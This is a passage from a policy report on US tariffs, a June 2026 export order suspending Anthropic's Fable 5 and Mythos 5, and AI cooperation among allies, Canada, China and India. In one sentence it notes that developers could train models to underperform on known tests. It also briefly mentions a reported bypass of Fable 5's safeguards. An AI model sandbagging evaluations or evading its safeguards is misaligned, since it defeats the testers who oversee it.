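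The United States pulled away from this work, while its allies carried on. If tariffs had damaged the work by destroying trust, the allies should have been the ones to pull away. Canada hosted the network's July 2025 meeting in Vancouver during its own tariff dispute with Washington. A year later, members met in Seoul and agreed to develop guidance for testing agents next.

If tariffs had been the main obstacle to cooperation, it should have improved soon after the Supreme Court weakened Trump's tariff powers in February 2026. Instead, the first of the US institute's directors that year left in April, and the institute lost most of its freedom to publish in June.

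The best evidence that trade disputes can disrupt allies' cooperation on AI is the US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025. In it, the two countries promised to strengthen the partnership between their institutes (White House, *Memorandum of Understanding*). But the deal would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement (BISI, *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*). In December the White House suspended the deal and said Britain had to make progress in the trade talks first (AJ Bell, *US suspends implementation of UK tech cooperation deal*). The United States wanted Britain to change its 2% tax on digital services and its rules on food and industrial goods.

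The United States used cooperation on AI as a bargaining chip in a trade dispute. The damage to safety testing seems to have been small. Both institutes stayed in the network, which published its shared practices two months later, and they ran their joint exercise in 2026. A longer suspension, or one that named the institutes, could have done more harm.

Tariffs may have had subtler effects that can't be seen from the dates. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, count only three published joint tests, the last from July 2025. Members may have shifted their effort to guidance, or they may have found a large test harder to organize without American money and staff. Either could have happened without tariffs, although a ministry busy with a trade dispute could also have had less time for joint projects.

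### Should the network admit China?

China signed the Bletchley and Paris declarations but has never belonged to the network. In February 2025, Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to the safety institutes. At a UN-backed summit in Geneva in July 2026, a Chinese government research academy called on organizations worldwide to pool their testing, according to Tanner and colleagues. Some experts at their discussion that month expected the United States and China to split over standards for AI agents.

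The case for admitting China to the network is mostly practical. In the first joint test, even close allies got different scores from the same model until they compared their code. American and Chinese officials who tested models separately would probably disagree more, and each might suspect the other of dishonesty. People in member countries also use Chinese open-weight models, and a Chinese institute could pass testers' findings to the developers. It could also help check the Mandarin versions of the tests.

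Opponents worry most about what members would have to share. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains details that could help someone build one, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to appear less capable than it is. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute favours openness about methods but would withhold sensitive data on weapons and cyberattacks. Another concern is that a Chinese institute might not be able to publish bad news about a Chinese model. This is a fair concern, but it now applies to some extent to the American institute too.

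Politics would be a bigger obstacle than secrecy to China joining the network. Six of its ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting technology from hostile states, and the United States might leave if China joined. The others would then lose a member that contributes little to the joint tests but has agreements to examine unreleased models from the leading American companies.

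Full membership is therefore hard to justify for now, but the objections to a single joint test are much weaker. The institutes have mostly used public tests and have published their results, so a Chinese team could take part in a test on fraud or languages without seeing anything secret. The team could also start without an invitation, by repeating one of the published tests on a Chinese model and releasing its code and scores.

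## The June 2026 order cutting foreign access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new models from the American developer Anthropic. In response, the company switched both off for everyone, and Fable 5, the one on general sale, was unavailable for 19 days. The order was an export control, so it could have caused distrust of American suppliers independently of tariffs. Allied governments protested, but most of the measures they pointed to predated the order. Usage figures show no general move to Chinese models.

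### How the order came and went

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| June 15–17 | Allies raise the order at the G7 summit in Évian |
| June 26 | Selected American institutions regain Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

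The two models are versions of the same system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems.

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the affected models, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for Americans too. Its older models stayed available.

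The government was concerned that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the reported bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

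On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

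The department lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic was still negotiating its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

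The order worked by the strict standard for AI rules because it changed what a leading developer released. It did so within hours, and Washington needed no other government's consent. But it reached only American companies. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model outside the order, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5.

### Why the legal step was new

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a company privately that certain exports need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department often sends such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular customers in China. The Anthropic letter instead applied to every foreign national in every country.

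The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds for the order. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

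Neither ground had previously covered the use of a model over the internet. When a programmer in Toronto sends a question to a model in Virginia, the model stays in Virginia and only the answer crosses the border. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that such remote access to software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it.

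On June 18 four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the notice and review process in the 2018 law. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

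Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that such letters need no review by other departments. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. The scheme for sharing models before release is less voluntary than the executive order suggests, since Kessler also said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid it.

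### What allied governments said and did

Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, wrote that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk." Anthropic could not restore access by itself, so EU officials then held talks with the White House. TNW's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been discussing access to Mythos with Anthropic days before the order. The US government later lifted the controls for all countries at once, and ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September.

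Virkkunen urged the "swift adoption" of a package that would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. But the Commission had presented the package before the order, and the European Parliament and member states still had to negotiate it (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron went further and said "we" would not buy AI models if "you can just flip the switch" overnight (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026). The EU nevertheless joined Pax Silica the same month.

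Britain's prime minister at the time, Keir Starmer, sought an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain" and that the country needed more AI capability of its own. In a House of Lords debate on June 16, another minister pointed to spending of £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for AI hardware.

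The order can't have caused much of this, because Britain made its main computing announcements at London Tech Week, earlier the same week (Hazell 2026, *UK Sovereign AI*). When a peer proposed a publicly funded British model, the minister promised only to raise it with the department. The government preferred to invest in technologies that other countries would need, such as new kinds of chips.

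Britain's access also suffered in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the AI Security Institute, although comparable American organizations had it, according to a Financial Times report summarized in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason. Shortly before, OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release, so American companies as a group had not cut Britain off.

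Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he added. Gillies and Ma (2026) report in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* that he connected the order to his existing goal of doubling Canada's exports to countries other than the United States within a decade. Because Carney used both the tariffs and the order to support this policy, it is hard to separate their effects on Canada's later actions. He did not name a supplier that Canada would drop.

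Canada's cyber defence agency had used Anthropic's most advanced model before the shutdown. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) responded by calling for legal assurances that Canadian firms would face the same security requirements as American ones. Such assurances would secure Canada's access to American AI but also make the country more dependent on it.

**The Gulf states.** Omran Sharaf, the Emirati official, told Axios that it was "too early to tell" what the order would mean for his country's hopes of gaining autonomy by working with trusted partners. He also argued that the United States needs its technology deployed around the world to keep its position. The Emirates and Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, so neither had turned away from the United States.

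### Did the order push users to Chinese models?

Several analysts expected the order to increase the use of Chinese open models. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research as saying it would "push scale for Chinese open-source models". Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, predicted that much of the world would, "at least on the margin", prefer Chinese open-weight models, which Washington can't switch off.

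The best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that developers use to send requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, has a table of each company's weekly share of OpenRouter's traffic, measured in tokens, though it groups some companies together.

| Company | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
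| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai, maker of the GLM models | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

GLM probably took much of its new share from other Chinese models, although the post concludes that it took the share Anthropic lost. After the order, the other four Chinese companies lost more share than Z.ai gained, so the combined Chinese share fell slightly. The zeros for early June can't be quite right, because the post's daily figures show an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day, between 1% and 2% of the total. Correcting them would make the drop in the Chinese share a little larger.

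Z.ai also released a new model, GLM-5.2, within days of the order, and at a tenth of Fable 5's price it would have attracted users even without the order. Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter in the last week of June was still about a fifth higher than in the week before it launched Fable 5, because OpenRouter as a whole was growing.

These figures don't separate foreign users from American ones, and both groups lost the models, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. They also leave out anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately, which a ministry or bank worried about being cut off would be especially likely to do.

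Figures for later in the summer don't show a jump either. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Chinese models carried more than 60% of OpenRouter's traffic, about the same as before the order. Among American companies on the platform, the Chinese share reached a record 58% in mid-July. Fortune attributes this to price. Gordon gives a price per million output tokens of $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 for Fable 5.

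Small differences between these counts mean little. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts OpenRouter's traffic in July at 58 trillion tokens a week, while Fortune's figure is just over 20 trillion. The paper also finds that use of closed models grew strongly from January 2025, even as they lost market share.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment, comparing programmers who lost Fable 5 with others who used Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 throughout. Fable 5 scored about 11 points higher on a standard coding test, but programmers did not finish more work with it. Many users may therefore have had little reason to leave Anthropic. The study covers only Anthropic's own coding tool, though, so it can't show how many people switched to a Chinese model.

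No public usage or download figures for June to August isolate the effect of the order. The available figures make a large, immediate shift to Chinese models unlikely, but a small or slow one could easily go unnoticed. Some of those looking for a replacement also stayed with American companies. For example, Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence.

Chinese models are imperfect insurance. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that countries relying on them are exposed if Beijing changes its policy, for example after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

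### Losing a supply and paying a tariff

The June order, unlike US tariffs, cut off foreign customers' access to American models, and they could not regain it by paying more.

Suppose a Canadian company spends $200,000 a year on an American model and earns $10 million a year from a service that depends on it. A 10% price rise would cost the company $20,000 a year. Losing the model for 19 days with no replacement would cost it about $520,000 in sales. A backup model would prevent most of that loss, so the company has good reason to pay for a second supplier, which could be American, European or Chinese.

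A cut-off may also do more lasting damage to trust than a tariff. A company can plan for a known tariff and share the cost with its buyers and suppliers. Customers had no warning of the June cut-off. Lifting the controls restored their service, but Lutnick kept the power to cut them off again.

The direct harm was probably small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that most European tasks did not need the best model, and that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available. European governments had also not yet built American models deeply into public services. If they do so over the next few years, the same order would do much more damage.

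The government's defenders reply that Washington was responding to a dangerous product, not trying to punish its allies. City AM cites reports that officials originally wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely. One member of the House of Lords made a similar case, noting that American companies had lost access too. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the administration blamed the company's "recklessness". A Commerce Department spokesperson stressed that officials had worked quickly to resolve the problem.

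This account of the motive is fairly convincing. A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also argues that the order was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. But it concedes that the order restricted people by nationality rather than by the threat they posed, so it did not cover American cybercriminals. The partial release on June 26 also put American institutions ahead of allied agencies that wanted the same model to defend their networks.

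For a foreign buyer, the motive for the order matters less than whether access could be cut again. Published criteria and a notice period would reduce that worry far more than assurances of good intentions. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

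## Canada between US tariffs and China

Canada has kept its restrictions on Chinese suppliers in AI, although it should be among the first allies to turn to Chinese technology if US tariffs push allies that way. It depends on the American market more than almost any other ally, faces unusually heavy tariffs, and made a trade arrangement with China in January 2026. But that arrangement covers cars, metals and food. For AI, Canada has put public money into domestic computing, which still relies heavily on American companies.

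### The tariffs and the talks

Nearly 72% of Canada's goods exports went to the United States in 2025 (Wiseman and Gillies, 2026, *US imposes 50% tariffs on $20 billion worth of Canadian products*). Canadian cars face a 25% US tariff, and steel and aluminium face up to 50%. On August 22, 2026, the United States added a 50% tariff on $20 billion of other goods, including hockey sticks and tongue depressors. These goods make up about 5% of what Canada sells to the United States each year.

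The August tariffs rest on Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which no president had used for this purpose before. It allows tariffs of up to 50% on countries that discriminate against American businesses, requires no investigation and sets no time limit. After the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February, Section 338 gave Trump another way to threaten a single country at short notice.

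Two days before the tariffs began, the two governments had seemed close to a deal. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said Canada had made new demands and gone back on earlier commitments. Carney blamed last-minute changes to the American terms and suspended the talks. On August 25 he announced matching tariffs of up to 50% on about $20 billion of American goods (CBS News, *Canada imposing tariffs of up to 50% on $20 billion*).

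Talks have since resumed, and Canadian officials hope for a preliminary agreement around the G20 summit in Miami on December 14–15 (Percival 2026, *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*). Their deadline is January 1, when Trump has threatened to double the tariff on cars to 50%. In late November Greer said the two sides were "fairly close", but cars, steel, aluminium and lumber remained unresolved (Percival 2026, *Trump administration signals opening for Canada trade deal*). The further tariffs that Washington proposed that week would not apply to Canada (Caruso-Moro 2026, *U.S. trade deal must ‘accommodate’ Canada, says Trump’s representative*).

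Kapelos, Ha and Walsh (2026) reported in *Canada makes case for U.S. trade deal sooner rather than later* that Canada's negotiators have argued in private for settling soon rather than enduring two more years of economic pain. This fits the idea that tariffs work as bargaining leverage.

The same pressure has already once moved Canadian digital policy closer to what the US wanted. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

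### The January arrangement with China

Canada's dispute with China began partly because Canada had followed the United States. In October 2024, after the United States took similar measures, Canada put tariffs of 100% on Chinese electric vehicles and 25% on Chinese steel and aluminium (Smith 2025, *Canada-China relations at a ‘turning point,’ Carney says after sit-down with Xi*). China retaliated in March 2025 with duties on more than $2.6 billion of Canadian farm and food products, and added duties on canola seed in August (Vimal 2026).

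Carney and Xi agreed to undo part of this in Beijing on January 16, 2026, and extended the arrangement in November.

| Goods | Before | Under the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese electric vehicles | 100% | 6.1% on up to 49,000 a year at first |
| Canadian canola seed | About 85% | About 15% |
| Canadian canola meal, peas, lobster and crab | Additional Chinese tariffs | Additional tariffs suspended from March 2026 to the end of 2028 |
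| Canadian frozen pork and some seafood | Additional Chinese tariffs | Additional tariffs suspended in 2027 and 2028 |
| Some Chinese steel and aluminium products | 25% | Canadian exemptions until the end of 2028, with 32 more categories added in November |

The duty on a car with an import price of C$35,000 falls from at least C$35,000 to about C$2,100. But the quota covers less than 3% of Canada's new-car market, about the volume China sold there before the dispute, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). The quota will rise over time, Castillo (2026) reported in *Xi and Carney call for deeper ties as Canada looks beyond US*. The American carmaker Tesla, which exports from China and already had North American certification, was likely to be among the first companies to benefit, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla, Volvo Set to Be First Winners of China-Canada EV Deal* (2026).

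China also can't replace the American market. Canada's exports to China were C$30 billion in 2024, and it wants to raise them 50% by 2030. That would add C$15 billion, or about $11 billion. Canada sells the United States around $400 billion of goods a year, so even reaching that target would offset a loss of less than 3% of those sales.

The January documents contain nothing on AI, telecoms equipment or data, and mention telecommunications only in a promise to fight telecom and cyber fraud. The joint statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2026), covers trade, energy, finance, policing, culture and international institutions. The two sides signed eight other documents, on subjects such as pet food, wooden buildings and tourism.

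### How Washington responded

Bloomberg's *Canada Inks Trade Deal With China in Break From Trump Agenda* (2026) described the arrangement as a pivot in Canadian foreign policy. Trump first said Carney was right to seek a deal with China. About a week later, he threatened a 100% tariff on all Canadian goods if Canada went ahead, and accused Carney of wanting to turn the country into a "drop off port" for Chinese products. Carney replied that Canada was not seeking a free trade agreement with China. The arrangement took effect, and Trump did not impose the 100% tariff.

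According to Carney, the United States later asked for final approval over Canada's trade agreements with other countries, then withdrew the demand (Percival 2026, *Canada signs new deals with China after Trump drops trade demand*). The same report describes three agreements between the Canadian and Chinese finance ministries, financial regulators and central banks, which came out of talks in Vancouver in November. So US objections did not stop Canada from widening its economic ties with China, although they may have discouraged a full free trade agreement.

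### Carney's case for middle powers

On January 20, four days after the Beijing agreement, Carney spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He argued that large powers now use trade, finance and supply chains as weapons, and that a smaller country negotiates from weakness when it deals with one of them alone. He said middle powers should therefore build up their own economies and cooperate in different groups on different issues, an approach he called "variable geometry". For example, a country might work with Europe on defence and with other partners on minerals.

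On AI, he wanted countries to avoid being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the companies, mostly American, that run the largest cloud data centres. *Canada's AI Playbook*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the speech as the basis of Canada's current AI policy, which combines domestic computing capacity, laws against specific harms and coalitions on particular issues.

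Canada has found trading partners besides China. According to Reuters' *As Trump courts Xi and Putin, middle powers make their own moves* (2026), it concluded free trade talks with the Philippines and moved closer to an agreement with ASEAN before the November summit. These moves fit a general search for alternatives better than a turn to China alone.

### Carney and Xi in Shenzhen

Carney met Xi again on November 17, two days before Trump did. According to the Canadian readout, summarized in EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), the two leaders recognized AI's potential and risks, supported safe and responsible development, and agreed to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance. The readout names no organization to do this and gives no timetable.

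The Chinese account, published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney* (2026), is broader. In it, Carney lists AI among the areas where Canada wants stronger cooperation, along with trade, new energy, farm products and tourism. Canada's readout supports only the narrower claim of cooperation on AI governance, which could mean discussing tests and incident reports. Cooperation on AI in general could include research or purchases.

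The trade results were far more detailed. Percival's *Canada and China Strike New Trade Deal Ahead of Trump Summit* lists the products on which China suspended its additional tariffs, including C$39.4 million of Canadian sea cucumbers. The measures in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney advances Canada’s strategic partnership with China* (2026) include a trade mission, a year of e-commerce and scholarships for 850 students, but no AI project.

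The next day, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Carney called the lack of global AI governance "an enormous risk". He cited dangers to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity. As first steps, he proposed that governments develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. EconoTimes found no indication of who would organize this or how countries would take part.

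The proposal still addresses a gap, because the new US–China incident channel leaves out every other country. Canada could start with the other safety institutes in the testing network it already belongs to.

### What Canada builds and buys in AI

Canada published a national AI strategy in 2017, before any other country, and its universities produced much of the research behind today's models. American companies have commercialized most of it, often by buying Canadian start-ups or hiring their researchers. The government introduced a broad AI bill in 2022, but it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

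Canada's current AI strategy, AI for All, came out in June 2026. It aims to protect people from harm, spread the use of AI, build infrastructure under Canadian control and help domestic companies grow. On October 29, at the Montreal research institute Mila, Carney made an announcement on AI and digital sovereignty. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Canada does not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border".

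Canada's main public commitment is C$2 billion for computing. At the chip price used in the draft US–China treaty, that would buy about 46,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.3% of the world's AI computing capacity. In practice it would buy fewer, because some of the money has to pay for buildings and power. The American company Meta plans to spend C$13 billion, more than six times as much, on a single data centre in Alberta.

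Canada also has its own developer, Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. In December 2024 the federal government announced C$240 million to help Cohere obtain computing power in Canada. The company chose an American firm, CoreWeave, to provide the data centre. Federal departments also buy cloud services from American companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

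Canada has been much stricter with Chinese suppliers. In May 2022 it announced a ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment in its 5G mobile networks, and in February 2025 it restricted DeepSeek's chatbot on government devices. Both decisions came before the broad US tariffs of April 2025. If the tariffs had pushed Canada towards Chinese technology, easing these restrictions would have been an obvious concession to offer in return for better access to the Chinese market. Neither the January documents nor the measures listed in November ease them.

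Some Canadian start-ups surely run Chinese open-weight models, though public policy wouldn't show this. But price would explain their choice at least as well as US tariffs would, and there is no sign that the Canadian government encourages it.

### Did the tariffs cause the sovereignty policy?

The tariffs can't have started Canada's spending on AI, because the C$2 billion for computing and the money for Cohere both date from 2024, before Trump returned to office. Canada already had an economic reason to invest, since American companies were earning most of the money from Canadian research.

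The tariffs probably made the policy more urgent. After the August talks collapsed, Carney said that "America has changed" and that the two countries would not return to their old relationship. Lametti's worry about hyperscalers also suggests a loss of trust, since no tariff applies to cloud services. But the Council on Foreign Relations names both the trade war and the June order on Anthropic's models as sources of this concern. The order is the more direct reason to want domestic computing, because it took an AI model away from Canadian users.

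### The case for diversification and its critics

The government argues that having other customers and suppliers helps Canada negotiate better and lose less if talks fail. Carney made the threat explicit on November 16, saying Canada could turn to Chinese carmakers if talks with Trump failed to preserve an integrated North American car industry. Even a small alternative can help in a negotiation if the other side wants to keep it from growing.

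Critics worry about what China gains. The political scientist Nelson Wiseman thought the January agreement was good for both countries, but said China was "driving a small wedge between Canada and the U.S." (WTOP 2026). China has also faced allegations of interfering in Canadian elections. Electric cars raise a more specific security problem because they carry cameras, microphones and internet connections. A January 2025 US rule bans Chinese software in new connected cars starting with the 2027 model year, so Canada is admitting vehicles that the United States considers a security risk.

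The danger is limited at 49,000 cars a year, and Canada could impose its own rules on the cars' software and data. Military cooperation has continued. On December 2 Canada's ambassador to Washington cited joint defence work, including NORAD, the two countries' shared air defence command. The January arrangement has therefore not broken the security relationship, although a large Chinese car industry in Canada would test it much more severely.

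Another criticism, which is largely right, is that the sovereignty policy leaves Canada almost as dependent on American companies as before. Meta's data centre will add computing power in Canada, but Meta will control it. American law can also require American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad. Even a data centre that Canada owns would probably need American chips, which Washington can refuse to license for export.

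Domestic computing is still useful as insurance. Washington could block new chips, but it could not easily switch off those already installed in a Canadian-owned data centre. During another cut-off like the one in June, a hospital could keep running a Cohere or open-weight model there, even if that model was worse than the American one it replaced. C$2 billion is far too little to compete with American developers, but it may be enough to keep essential public services working.

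The dispute over cars is the part of the trade conflict most likely to bring more Chinese technology into Canada. Richardson (2026) reported in *Carney secures China trade concessions as tensions over auto investment persist* that Carney's efforts to attract Chinese carmakers were complicating the reset with Beijing. If Trump doubles the car tariff on January 1, Canada will have more reason to offer those companies factories and a larger quota. It would then have to decide whether to accept their software too, or be as cautious with cars as it has been with phone networks.

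## India and Malaysia under US tariffs

India and Malaysia are freer than Canada to choose between the United States and China, because neither is a treaty ally of either power. US tariffs hit India much harder than Malaysia in 2025, yet India joined Pax Silica, the American coalition, while Malaysia was not among the 24 signatories known by June 2026. Washington won promises on technology from both countries during tariff talks. But Malaysia had not ratified its agreement by July 2026, and its recent conduct over AI chips has tracked American export controls more closely than tariffs.

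The table gives the general US rate on each country's goods, leaving out exemptions and tariffs on particular industries.

| Date | India | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced in April 2025 | 26% | 24% |
| End of August 2025 | 50% | 19% |
| Early February 2026 | 18% | 19% |
| After the Supreme Court ruling, late February 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| Since July 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| Further tariff proposed in November 2026 | 25%, or 17% with a trade agreement | 18% |

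### India's 50% tariff and the thaw with Beijing

On August 6, 2025, Trump ordered an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods, effective August 27. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Threats to the United States* (2025) gives India's imports of Russian oil as the reason. The order added to an existing 25% tariff, bringing the total to 50%, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *President Trump announces additional tariffs on India for Russian Federation oil purchases* (2025). A week earlier, Trump had also complained about India's purchases of Russian weapons and called India's tariffs "far too high", according to CBS News' *Trump hits India with additional 25% tariff over Russian oil imports*. None of these complaints concerned AI or Chinese technology.

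India's foreign ministry called the new tariff unfair and unjustified. It said that India bought Russian oil to secure energy for 1.4 billion people, and that other countries were doing the same.

Four days after the tariff took effect, Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Xi in Tianjin, on his first visit to China in seven years. The thaw between the two countries was already well under way when the broad US tariffs came in April 2025. Relations had collapsed in 2020, when a clash on the Himalayan border killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. In October 2024 the two governments agreed on how their troops would patrol the disputed areas, and Modi and Xi met in Russia days later. In January 2025 the governments agreed in principle to restore direct flights.

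The tariff may have made Modi keener to be seen with Xi, and it probably sped up some practical steps. But it can't explain the border agreement, which made the other steps possible. India leaves Washington out of its own account. In Tianjin, Modi said that nobody should view relations between India and China through the lens of a third country.

### Which restrictions India loosened

In 2020 India began requiring government approval for all investment from countries that share a land border with it. After the clash it banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps, and in 2021 it left Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials.

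India has since eased the investment rule. In March 2026 the cabinet allowed small, non-controlling Chinese stakes without prior approval, and promised faster decisions on proposals to make electronic components, industrial machinery and materials for solar panels. Indian factories need these products, and Chinese companies make them cheaply. The change did not lift the app bans or let Huawei into Indian phone networks.

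The timing also counts against tariffs as the main cause. By March the US rate on India had fallen from 50% to 10%, so the pressure was far lower than in the autumn. Indian manufacturers had complained for years about how hard it was to get Chinese parts and engineers into the country, and the calmer border made it politically easier to help them.

India treated AI models differently from telecoms equipment. In January 2025, before the tariffs, its IT minister said the country would host DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers, which keeps users' data out of China. Around the same time, the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. So India was willing to use a cheap Chinese model if it controlled the computers, and it was wary of American chatbots as well as Chinese ones.

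### India's trade deal and its entry into Pax Silica

On February 2, 2026, Trump announced a trade deal under which the United States would cut its tariff on India to 18% and drop the penalty for buying Russian oil. Trump said India had agreed to stop buying it. A joint statement four days later set out a framework for an interim agreement. India planned to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years, and the two sides expected more trade in AI chips and other data-centre equipment.

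India signed the Pax Silica Declaration on February 20, during the AI summit in New Delhi (Arab News, *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI*, 2026). It also signed a bilateral statement on AI that the Indian foreign ministry described as an addendum to the declaration (Joseph, *India joins Pax Silica Initiative at India AI Impact Summit 2026*). The US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs the same day.

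This sequence fits the leverage explanation fairly well. India was absent when Pax Silica launched in December 2025, while it still faced the 50% tariff, and it joined two weeks after Washington offered relief. But the American ambassador had announced the invitation in January, before the tariff cut. India also had its own reasons to join. It wants American chips, it has a border rivalry with China, and an expert quoted by Arab News thought membership would help Delhi shape the global AI order.

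India's actions after the ruling help to separate these motives, because it slowed down on trade but not on technology. An Indian delegation postponed a trip to Washington planned for the following days, and the interim agreement was still unsigned in November. Commerce Secretary Rajesh Agrawal said on November 18 that the talks were nearly finished but that signing had to wait for Washington's new tariff framework (Webindia123's *India-US trade deal signing awaits new US tariff framework, says Commerce Secretary* (2026)). India still stayed in Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, when it faced a 10% tariff.

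Agrawal's caution makes sense given what India wants from the deal. Deccan Chronicle's *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs* (2026) says that India hopes to keep its exports competitive and gain an edge over other Asian manufacturers. Outlook India's *A Tariff Advantage, Not Yet A Trade Deal* (2026) names Vietnam and Bangladesh as the countries whose terms India wants to beat, and lists farm goods among the remaining disputes. The gap between rates therefore matters to India as much as its own rate. Under the November proposals, if both countries reached agreements, India would pay 17% and Vietnam 20%, giving Indian exporters an advantage of three percentage points. If only Vietnam reached an agreement, India would pay 25%, five points more than Vietnam.

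On November 27, two days after Washington published those proposals, Commerce Minister Piyush Goyal said a deal was close to completion (Business Standard's *India-US trade deal close to completion* (2026)). The threat may have added some urgency, but the two sides were already close. Agrawal had described the talks in much the same way a week before the proposals came out.

### Malaysia's one-day Huawei announcement

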